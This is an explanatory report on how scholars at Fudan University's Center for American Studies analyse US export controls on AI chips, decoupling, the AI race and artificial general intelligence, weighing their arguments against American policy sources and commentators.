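# Fudan University's Center for American Studies on US–China rivalry in AI and technology

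## The centre, its scholars and the US measures they study

The Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai is one of China's oldest and best-known academic institutes for studying the United States. Its scholars work on American politics, diplomacy, society and economic policy, and in recent years several of them have studied the American effort to keep advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI) from China. They are well placed to interpret Washington's policies because they have long-standing contacts with American think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and advise China's Foreign Ministry. They also publish enough in English for outsiders to follow their arguments. They sometimes disagree with one another, so it matters which scholar holds a particular view.

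### Origins and change of purpose

In April 1984 President Ronald Reagan gave a speech at Fudan. After the visit, people at the university agreed that young Chinese understood too little about the United States, and that Fudan should train scholars to study it systematically. Wu Xinbo, the centre's director, gave this account in an interview with the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*, which Pekingnology published in English as *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026).

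Fudan opened the centre in 1985 under Xie Xide, a semiconductor physicist who was then the university's president. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had founded an American studies institute four years earlier, but Fudan's was the first at a mainland university, according to *American Studies in China*, a case study Sun Zhe wrote while deputy director of the centre. The American Schools and Hospitals Abroad programme, part of the US Agency for International Development, helped to equip the centre through the Fudan Foundation in Washington, according to the centre's short official history. In December 2000 the Chinese Ministry of Education designated the centre a key research institute for the humanities and social sciences, and the ministry and the university have funded it since. Wu became director in March 2013, following Xie, Ni Shixiong and Shen Dingli.

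The centre took up technology late. Some two decades after its founding, Sun listed its recognised strengths as regional security and arms control, the US Congress, China–US relations, American religion and the theory of international relations. Shen was the only one of the seven professors in Sun's staff table to list export controls as a research interest, and Shen's field was nuclear arms control and nonproliferation. All fifteen full-time researchers had studied in the United States for at least a year.

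Wu joined in 1992, when relations between the two countries kept breaking down, and remembers the work of that time as a search for ways to rebuild trust and restore cooperation. As American policy turned towards competition, the question became how China should respond to "containment and pressure" and protect its interests. Wu's word "containment" implies a motive that American officials would dispute, since they describe their controls as protection for national security. Wu says openly that the research has always aimed to serve China's development. That aim helps explain which questions the centre's scholars ask, but it is no reason to dismiss their work.

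### Who writes about what

Fudan University's Center for American Studies now has ten professors and four associate professors, according to its fuller profile. Five people do most of the writing on technology rivalry, and the recent titles listed on the centre's home page roughly show how they divide the subject.

Wu covers US–China relations as a whole and American grand strategy. He edits the centre's journal, *Fudan American Review*, and his name is on its annual *Strategic Report on Sino-U.S. Relations*. The volume on 2025 came out in August 2026, so the series is better for considered judgments than for current events. Cai Cuihong is the technology specialist and published a book in 2025 on cyber governance in China. Song Guoyou works on economics, and his 2025 book is about how US economic strategy towards China moved from interdependence to strategic competition. Zhao Minghao writes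 about diplomacy and the search for stability between the two governments. Xin Qiang's recent work ranges from summit diplomacy to American policy on the seed industry, and he also comments on AI in the Chinese press.

Cai is also deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a separate body with its own staff and website. Some of Cai's work appears under that centre's name, as does work by people outside the Center for American Studies. For example, *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) is by Yao Xu, the governance centre's secretary-general, and Li Chenyao, a research assistant there. The article is useful on the American measures, but it is not evidence of the Center for American Studies' own views.

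### Particular firms: the first Trump term

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software and know-how abroad. The goods at issue here are mainly advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the American rules. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows it to keep a list of foreign persons it judges a threat to US security or foreign policy, and to change its rules without advance notice or public comment, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Its best-known list is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to an organisation on that list, and the department often refuses.

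In an August 2026 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai briefly described how Washington has used these powers, dividing the decade into three stages, one for each administration. The interview is available in English as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

According to Cai, American officials in Trump's first term began to treat China's technological progress as a matter of national security rather than trade balances. AI was only one of several strategic technologies. The restrictions were "point-by-point", each aimed at a company that officials thought dangerous or a transaction that might pass on critical know-how. Cai's representative case is Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in May 2019. The administration also tightened investment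 screening and extended American export rules further beyond US territory.

### Inputs to frontier AI: the Biden years

According to Cai, Trump's officials had asked who might obtain a given technology, while Biden's asked what limits a country's AI capability and then looked for points along the supply chain where they could keep that limit low. They concluded that the limit was largely compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.

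Government records confirm this. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making semiconductors, with further limits on supercomputers. It revised these rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Cai adds that in 2024 the administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and to more chipmaking equipment and software tools.

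Biden's officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning they would guard a few critical technologies very strictly and leave other trade open. Cai objects that the yard kept growing as the United States added chips, equipment, software and memory. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm with no stake in the Chinese argument, describes the same trend in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It writes that the bureau has progressively widened its controls on advanced computing and chipmaking since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". Whether the wider controls have held China back is disputed.

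Biden's last large measure does not fit neatly into the three-stage scheme. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models. The rule went well beyond denying inputs to China, since Washington would have decided how much compute third countries could have. Cai accepts that the choices of third countries became part of the competition under Biden, so the second and third stages are less distinct than their labels suggest.

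### The whole stack: Trump's second term

Cai argues that the second Trump administration has moved from restricting China's access towards contesting "dominance over the global AI ecosystem". America's AI Action Plan of 2025 set out to export the full American AI technology stack to allies and partners. The stack is the set of layers an AI system needs: chips, data centres, models, software, applications and standards. Yao and Li report that Trump signed an executive order to promote these exports on 23 July 2025. The reasoning is that Chinese suppliers will find it hard to displace American chips, models and standards if a country's hospitals and ministries already rely on them.

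The Commerce Department opened the main phase of the resulting American AI Exports Program on 16 March 2026. Groups of companies could apply as a "pre-set" consortium, which has to cover every layer of the stack and keep a standing offer ready for foreign buyers, or as an "on-demand" consortium, which forms around one opportunity and supplies only the layers that the deal requires. By July the department had received 78 applications, three times its estimate, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose 33 consortia, which will get priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the department now uses where it wrote "AI" in the spring. Applications for specific export opportunities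 were due to open on 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a wire report carried by the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

Cai also finds this administration more transactional than its predecessor and more willing to use executive discretion. In an example from Yao and Li, the Commerce Department in 2025 authorised the export of chips equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted American security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

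A draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have made such bargains routine. Drawing on press reports, Yao and Li say it would have subjected buyers anywhere to scrutiny in proportion to the size of their order. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the least scrutiny. For orders above 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. Chipmakers' shares fell, White House officials disowned the draft, and by 13 March the administration had withdrawn it, three days before the exports programme moved ahead. Yao and Li conclude that Washington is now tightening access to the best chips while marketing American systems abroad.

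### Looser and tighter: chip sales since 2025

Cai insists that Trump's repeal of some Biden-era AI orders "in no sense represents a relaxation" of technology competition with China. That is defensible as a claim about competition, but the administration did loosen the rules on chip sales for part of this period. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 15 January 2026 it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chip exports to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

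To meet the conditions, a chip had to score below 21,000 on total processing performance, a regulatory measure that multiplies calculating speed by the bit length of the operations, and stay within a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Shipments of any product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and buyers had to screen their own users.

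US policy reversed direction from the spring. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on a point that the abandoned Diffusion Rule had left unclear. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the recipient operates elsewhere. Data centres already running such equipment could continue for the time being.

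A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule restricting this practice on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect four days later. Worldwide, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's lawyers put the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. That is roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling set in January, a small fraction of a modern AI data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days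 to obtain a licence. The bureau also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying American-owned buyers, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

The bureau's announcement did not name China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, was blunter. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he praised the rule for keeping chips from "our foremost enemy". The announcement also said, surprisingly, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, one of the year's toughest controls. Cai had warned in August against assuming that the Treasury is the moderate department in Washington.

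On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, the oldest instrument in Cai's three stages. Three have "Megaspeed" in their names, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Yao and Li had written about Megaspeed in March, citing press reports that it bought chips through Malaysian subsidiaries and leased the computing power to customers abroad. Within about a week, the administration had listed individual firms, restricted compute and promoted the export of the American stack, so Cai's stages are better understood as sets of measures that accumulated than as periods that ended.

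Another measure is on hold. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have multiplied the number of Chinese firms affected. Soon after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, it suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). This November it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027.

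## What they say about chip export controls and decoupling

### A war fought with technology policy

Cai Cuihong thinks the United States restricts technology exports mainly to remain the world's dominant power. Cai argues this most fully in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (roughly, "The 'Warfare' Strategy in US Technology Competition with China"), a 2025 Chinese journal article written with Wang Biye, then a master's student at Fudan.

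Cai and Wang start from power transition theory, the idea that major wars are most likely when a rising state nears the leading one in strength. China's economy grew from about 40% of the size of America's in 2010 to 64% in 2023. In their view, this alarmed Washington, which responded with something like a preventive war fought with technology policies. Some of these policies are defensive, such as research funding and visas for foreign engineers. The offensive ones use four strategies taken from Robert Pape's and Thomas Schelling's work on military force.

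Attrition wears down an opponent's resources. One of their examples is the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which gave the US government more power to block Chinese investment in American technology companies. Punishment inflicts pain until the opponent loses the will to fight, and they cite the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which keeps new telecoms equipment from Huawei and other blacklisted firms off the American market. Denial reduces the opponent's ability to fight. They class export controls as denial, including the 2024 decision to revoke licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. Risk means creating a situation that might escalate out of control, so that the opponent backs down. Their example is building technology alliances, such as the "Chip 4" group of semiconductor producers, which could isolate China.

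The comparison fits some of these measures better than others. Denial is a fair description of the chip controls, and their American supporters would hardly object to it. But coercion in war normally comes with a demand, and the target can end the coercion by giving in. Cai and Wang name no concession that would satisfy Washington, and there may not be one if the aim is simply to keep China behind. Their alliance example also looks more like ordinary containment than brinkmanship. The language of war fits awkwardly with their conclusion that cooperation still matters, which they support by citing the two governments' renewal of their science and technology agreement in December 2024.

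### The American case for controls

Chris McGuire is one of the clearest defenders of the controls. He led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he describes AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons anyone has created. He thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest security threat to the United States and its allies. He argues that compute is the most critical input, so selling China chips means helping a rival to arm. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

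McGuire also thinks Beijing will not accept real limits on dangerous AI as long as it believes it can catch up. He argues that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, which would give China a reason to negotiate seriously.

McGuire openly wants the US lead to be as large as possible, which is more or less what Cai and Wang accuse Washington of wanting. They disagree about the motive. McGuire fears what China could do with advanced AI, whereas Cai and Wang think the US is afraid of losing its position as hegemon. Both motives are probably at work, and data on chip sales won't distinguish between them.

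Some Americans doubt the security case too. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026, Triolo writes that officials did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, and that there is no evidence that a generative AI model has given any military a decisive new capability. Triolo has a stake in the debate, as a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, but the missing analysis is still a weakness. His point about military use is less reassuring, since the controls are meant to guard against what later models could do.

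### Did the controls backfire?

Wu Xinbo (2025) argues in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, an essay for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, that American restrictions led Beijing to invest more in its own technology, and that American firms lost a great deal of revenue in China as a result. In the long run, he expects the United States to lose both the Chinese market and its lead in innovation.

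Wu gives no figures for any of this. He concedes that the United States has had a "short-term gain of slowing down China's tech progress". *World Affairs* introduced its interview with Wu by asserting that American competition had failed to slow China's development, but Wu's essay does not support that claim.

Triolo supplies some of the missing evidence. He cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found the controls imposed significant costs on the American firms that make the protected technologies. He also reports that Chinese makers of chipmaking tools now compete with American ones outside China. But any export ban costs the exporter sales, even if the other side does not respond. Showing that the controls backfired requires evidence that the sales will not come back, or that American firms have so much less to spend on research that they fall behind. Triolo thinks both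 are likely, though neither has clearly happened yet.

Cai is more guarded than Wu, who had written eight months earlier that the controls had already backfired. In her August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai says that pressure can force progress but that the effect "is not automatic". She expects higher costs in the short term, a push towards domestic substitutes in the medium term and perhaps a reshaped industry in the long term. A leap in capability might follow, after a long process, if China builds up frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and a global user base at the same time. But she warns that the pressure could make the gap permanent if Chinese companies only duplicate one another's projects or produce poor substitutes.

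The export controls hurt Huawei early on. Cai and Wang report that the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five, and that the overseas share of its revenue dropped from 41% to 33% in about five years.

In an interview with a patriotic news site, Cai gives a long list of China's remaining weaknesses. She begins with advanced chips, including design, manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and the software that developers need. She also says that industrial and medical data follow inconsistent standards and move poorly between institutions, that China lacks experts who combine AI with fields such as biology, that many applications work but are not reliable enough for factories or hospitals, and that foreign customers worry about data security. Only the chip problems have much to do with American export controls.

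*The Business Security Dilemma* (Cai and Maquieira‑Alonzo, 2025) examines how companies respond to the American "weaponization" of semiconductors. The title plays on the "security dilemma" of international relations theory, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave other states feeling less safe. In the August interview, Cai describes how the controls divide American firms. Nvidia fears that Chinese customers who cannot buy its chips will develop their own, so it wants to restrict only the most advanced products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports strict controls and argues that short-term revenue should not come before America's advantage in AI.

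### Chips and compute

The evidence from 2026 favours Wu on lost sales. Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. By the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, and American law helps Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best products out of China.

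In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire considered whether Chinese chips have made up for the American ones. He judges this by the total computing power a country can produce, which is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. The US Commerce Department had estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a press report implied about 300,000, rising to 600,000 in 2026. Nvidia was making about five million. On paper, Huawei's best chip roughly matched one that Nvidia had released three years earlier.

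McGuire then compared the two companies' published plans. In 2027 Nvidia's best chip would have about 26 times the performance of the one Huawei planned to release that year. If Nvidia made seven or eight million of its best chips, Huawei would need about 200 million of its own best chips to match their combined performance. McGuire thinks making that many would take most of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, even assuming a generous share of Huawei's chips came out usable.

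McGuire's best evidence against the backfire claim is Huawei's record. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. According to McGuire, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse.

Huawei has since sped up its plans, so some of this is out of date. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the version of the Ascend 960 for training AI models will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. It still trails Nvidia's top chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026). This is roughly the medium-term stage in Cai's sequence, in which domestic substitutes sell well but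 are scarce and inferior.

National totals show a similar gap. According to a Federal Reserve (2025) staff note, which Cai has cited, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. These shares are uncertain because the underlying data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and stop in July 2025. McGuire puts China's production in 2026 at about 2% of the AI computing power of American firms. The Federal Reserve figures cover machines in operation, while McGuire's covers chips made in one year, but if both estimates are even roughly right, much of the compute in China runs on foreign-made chips.

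Some of those chips arrived illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody has established how many chips were smuggled. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that senators could not even learn how many chips went to Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth.

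Both sides can cite the smuggling as evidence. It shows that chips get past the controls, as critics say, but also that Chinese buyers will pay smugglers for American chips rather than settle for Huawei's. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls have already made China self-sufficient.

### Kimi K3 and the narrow gap between models

The case against the controls is much stronger for models than for chips. Kimi K3, which caused alarm in Washington in the summer of 2026, is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. Cai takes it as proof that years of restrictions "failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier". She adds that K3's developer admits in its technical report that the model lags behind the best closed American models.

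The size of that lag depends on the measure. McGuire puts it at eight months. 申 and 董 (2026), two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, put the difference between the two countries' frontier models at only 2.7% in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* and conclude that China has drawn level. Both descriptions could be accurate, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a few percentage points can represent many months of work.

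The closeness of Chinese models to American ones doesn't show that the controls did nothing, because nobody can observe the models China would have built if it had been able to buy whatever it wanted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' progress to efficiency, and says that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made up for scarce chips with better memory management and synthetic training data. McGuire points instead to smuggled and rented American chips and to "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chatham House is right, the controls have pushed Chinese companies to innovate, whereas if McGuire is right, the controls need better enforcement. There is evidence for both explanations, but no one has worked out how much each contributed.

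McGuire replies that the narrow gap may not last, because developers need ever more compute to train leading models and serve them to users. The next two or three years should test this prediction. So far the gap has stayed small for longer than one would expect from the chip figures alone.

Cai thinks Washington could make things worse for itself by restricting Chinese models directly. When she spoke in August, American officials were discussing whether to put Chinese model developers on the Entity List or stop American companies from hosting their models. Cai thought they might reach the same result without announcing a ban, by making Chinese models legally and commercially risky to use. She says Chinese developers now measure themselves against closed American models and try to catch up. If they were shut out of the American market, they would compete to have the most widely used open-weight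 models in the rest of the world. Low prices and easy adaptation would matter more there than a few extra points on a test, and Cai believes Washington fears this contest most.

That is plausible, but a ban would hurt China too. Chinese developers would lose many of the American programmers who help improve and popularise open-weight models. Foreign users also need chips to run the models, and Huawei has few to spare.

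### How far decoupling has gone

Decoupling means deliberately cutting trade, investment and research ties between two economies, either entirely or in one sector. Wu calls complete separation of the American and Chinese economies "not only undesirable but impossible". In *Leading the tech revolution* (2025), a short English version of their argument published in *China Daily*, Cai and Wang urge Beijing to become self-reliant in key technologies while guarding against the risks of full decoupling.

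Song Guoyou, a deputy director of the centre, takes a calmer view of economic conflict than either. At a Fudan seminar in May 2025, which China Focus' *Fudan Scholars* reported, he described the trade war as "a controlled release of bilateral tensions". He thought the first round of tariffs had used up some of the rivalry's momentum and given each government a more realistic idea of the other, which made military conflict less likely. "A trade war is better than a hot war," he said. Song also attributed Trump's tariffs partly to domestic aims, such as reducing the federal debt and bringing factories home.

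This argument works better for tariffs than for technology. The two governments raised their tariffs above 100% in April 2025 and cut them to 30% and 10% a month later. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its software to run on Huawei's chips will not switch back so quickly. Regulation has already created what McGuire describes as two separate production systems for AI chips. Wu's claim that decoupling is "impossible" therefore holds for the two economies overall, but not for AI chips, the sector that matters most here. Research ties have also weakened. Cai and Wang report that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from 474,000 in 2019 to 324,000 in 2022, though the pandemic must account for some of the drop.

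### Rare earths and Wu's grand bargain

Wu proposes that the United States loosen its export controls on China and remove civilian firms, including Huawei, from the Entity List. In return, China would show restraint in limiting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The exchange is part of a "grand bargain" that also covers investment, Taiwan and the South China Sea.

Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets for products from consumer electronics to missiles, and China dominates their processing. At the seminar in May 2025 Wu regretted that China had not used them as leverage in Trump's first term, and called its tactics then "relatively simplistic". Beijing had already changed its approach by the time he spoke. On 4 April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets. Wu told *World Affairs* that the controls had the effect of "a single,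 decisive move", because the Trump administration had not expected Beijing to strike so hard. According to Pekingnology's translation, he thinks Washington learned that a country's vulnerability depends less on how much it trades than on whether it can replace what it buys. American officials reason in the same way about advanced chips. The two countries have a deal to discuss because each holds something the other cannot soon replace.

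Some of the concessions are harder to take back than others. The United States could put Huawei back on the Entity List, but it could not recall chips it had already sold, and Chinese developers would go on training models with them. China could bring back its mineral licences within days, but its leverage will shrink if the United States uses a quiet period to build its own mines and magnet plants. Triolo expects building them to take years, so the terms favour Beijing for the next few years.

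If the controls help China, as Wu's position implies, why would Beijing want them lifted? Cai's distinction between the short and the long term gives a reasonable answer. The controls hurt China now, while the benefits are some way off and may never come. Beijing might also keep many of the benefits after a deal, since it has learned not to rely on American suppliers and could go on funding Huawei while Chinese companies bought from Nvidia. Wu himself lists continued access to American technology among the things China needs for economic growth. His word "backfired" therefore makes most sense as a claim about America's long-term interests, which could be true even if the controls are hurting China this year.

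One weakness in this answer is that a deal would slow the domestic substitution that Wu describes as China's gain. Wu expects looser controls to raise American firms' share of the Chinese market, and some of that share would come from Huawei and Cambricon.

In *Can Washington still strike a grand bargain with Beijing?*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the Hong Kong law professor Richard Cullen is sympathetic to Wu but doubts that Washington is a fit partner. The United States attacked Venezuela, a close partner of China, days after Wu's essay appeared, and was soon moving forces to the Middle East. McGuire has the opposite worry, that loosening the controls in return for Chinese promises "gambles the United States' security on China's goodwill". He is writing about AI safety talks, but the objection applies equally to minerals.

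The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as civilian. Wu thinks Huawei is civilian and that Washington targets it because it is competitive. American officials suspect that any leading Chinese technology firm may end up serving the army. Triolo doubts that Beijing, for its part, will ever license rare-earth magnets for American weapons, so the Pentagon might get nothing from the deal.

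Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi endorsed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The November rules on remote access have since moved American chip policy away from Wu's terms, and Congress may soon limit what Trump can offer. At Huang's hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "that door must be slammed shut" on chip sales to China. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of the immersion lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing chips.

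## How they see the AI race and artificial general intelligence

### Who drives the American talk of a race

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Scholars at Fudan's Center for American Studies have tried to identify which Americans promote the idea that AI is a race one country will win and the other will lose, and what they gain from promoting it.

Zhao Minghao (2025) blames "technology hawks" in *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China*. The paper describes them as people in business, politics and academia who want the United States to defend its technological lead, speed up decoupling and curb China's development. The group emerged when technology companies and venture capital firms began to work closely with the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA. Zhao expected the group to gain influence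 in Trump's second term because so many of the technology elite had backed him.

That forecast was only partly right. The administration tightened chip controls in 2026, but it had first loosened them, which suited Nvidia. Technology executives have not acted together on China.

*The Tech Right and the Transformation of U.S. Technology Security Strategy* (2025), by Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua, a doctoral student at Fudan, describes an overlapping group, a loose coalition of Silicon Valley figures, venture capitalists and entrepreneurs. Its members are libertarians and accelerationists, who want less government and faster technological progress. Cai and Li think that investors' financial interests and the state's security aims have converged, which would explain why libertarians work with the Pentagon. They also expect domestic disputes, strained alliances and a backlash against technology to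 limit the group's influence. The two labels are not interchangeable, because someone can belong to the tech right and still want to sell chips to China.

American reporting supports part of this account. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials grew worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) after the release of ChatGPT. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, letting China build it first would be a disaster. But Jason Matheny, one of the people in Transformer's story, had researched existential risk at Oxford, so neither "technology hawk" nor "tech right" describes him well. It seems likely that some Americans promoted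 the race because they were frightened of AGI.

Cai and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), put more weight on Trump himself. They argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term treated AI as a tool, which they promoted and regulated to varying degrees, but that Trump in his second term treats leadership in AI as a form of national power and a display of his own power. Companies that Biden regulated have become partners in exercising that power. Michael Kratsios, formerly of the AI company Scale AI, runs the White House science office. In March 2026 the Army signed a ten-year, $20 billion contract with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and in May the Pentagon agreed to let seven technology companies deploy AI on its most secret networks.

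Anthropic objected to the military using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred contractors from using its technology on related projects. Cai and Wang Yibo conclude that Trump cares more about the security of his power than about the safety of the technology. Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model better at hacking than any before it, and the New York Times reported that the administration was considering government reviews of new models. Cai and Wang Yibo attribute this to the logic of power too, but their theory is hard to test because it explains both deregulation and regulation.

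In her August 2026 interview, Cai says that Americans agree on competing with China but disagree about how to do it, where the limits lie and how much to sacrifice. Republicans fear that early regulation will give China the lead, while Democrats fear that without regulation, a public backlash will eventually damage innovation. The Defense Department plans for worst cases, and the State Department has to consider whether allies will follow. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models, and start-ups worry about safety rules that only large firms could afford.

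Cai thinks talk of a Chinese threat also helps people win local arguments. In a dispute over a data centre in Utah, some people claimed that the project's opponents had links to China, but later conceded that they had no evidence for this.

Some Americans do reject the race. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the physicist Max Tegmark responded by warning of a "suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). The AI scholar Gary Marcus argues that the United States cannot win and should look for ways to cooperate. Cai discusses Marcus's view with some sympathy, but says it represents neither the American AI industry nor the government. Her claim of consensus is about right for policymakers.

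### Four pressures towards conflict

The "Thucydides trap" is political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Cai (2025), in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (roughly, "Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), thinks AI makes the trap more dangerous for China and the United States in some ways and less dangerous in others. She begins with four ways it makes conflict more likely.

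Cai thinks that, with AI, changes in countries' relative strength that once took decades could take a few years. A country with a lead in compute, data and models can use it to build better models, so its advantage compounds, and progress in one field spreads to others, from drones to drug design.

AI capabilities are also hard to observe. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's warheads and missiles by satellite and check the numbers under treaties. A government cannot measure a rival's AI this way, because it does not know how the rival trained its models or what the rival's army might do with them, so it may overestimate the threat and overreact.

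Each side also fears that it is running out of time. The United States worries that it will lose its lead within a few years, and China worries that export controls and American alliances will keep it in second place permanently. Both therefore have a reason to act early, and each sees the other's precautions as aggression.

Finally, AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. Software that reads medical images is similar to software that picks out targets, so no government can convincingly claim that its AI is purely civilian. Cai also borrows an argument from RAND, an American research organisation, that if AI-assisted attacks could cripple a country's command systems at the start of a war, holding back would become riskier and both sides would be more tempted to strike first.

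The argument about compounding is the weakest of the four, and Cai's own figures are evidence against it. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If leads compound, the American lead should have grown. Yet she also reports that the gap between the two countries' models on important tests shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing in 2024. Compounding may not have begun yet, or followers may be able to copy faster than leaders can advance. The other three pressures don't depend on whether leads compound.

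### Four restraints

Cai then lists four things that restrain the two rivals. One is their shared supply chains. An advanced AI system may depend on American chip designs, Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Chinese rare earths. American companies also want Chinese customers. Breaking these links would hurt both countries, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict.

China and the United States also share risks, since deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that escape human control would cross borders. Cai points out that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, despite their mistrust. She adds that safety work, unlike new weapons, can reassure a rival, because a more transparent and controllable model is less frightening to everyone.

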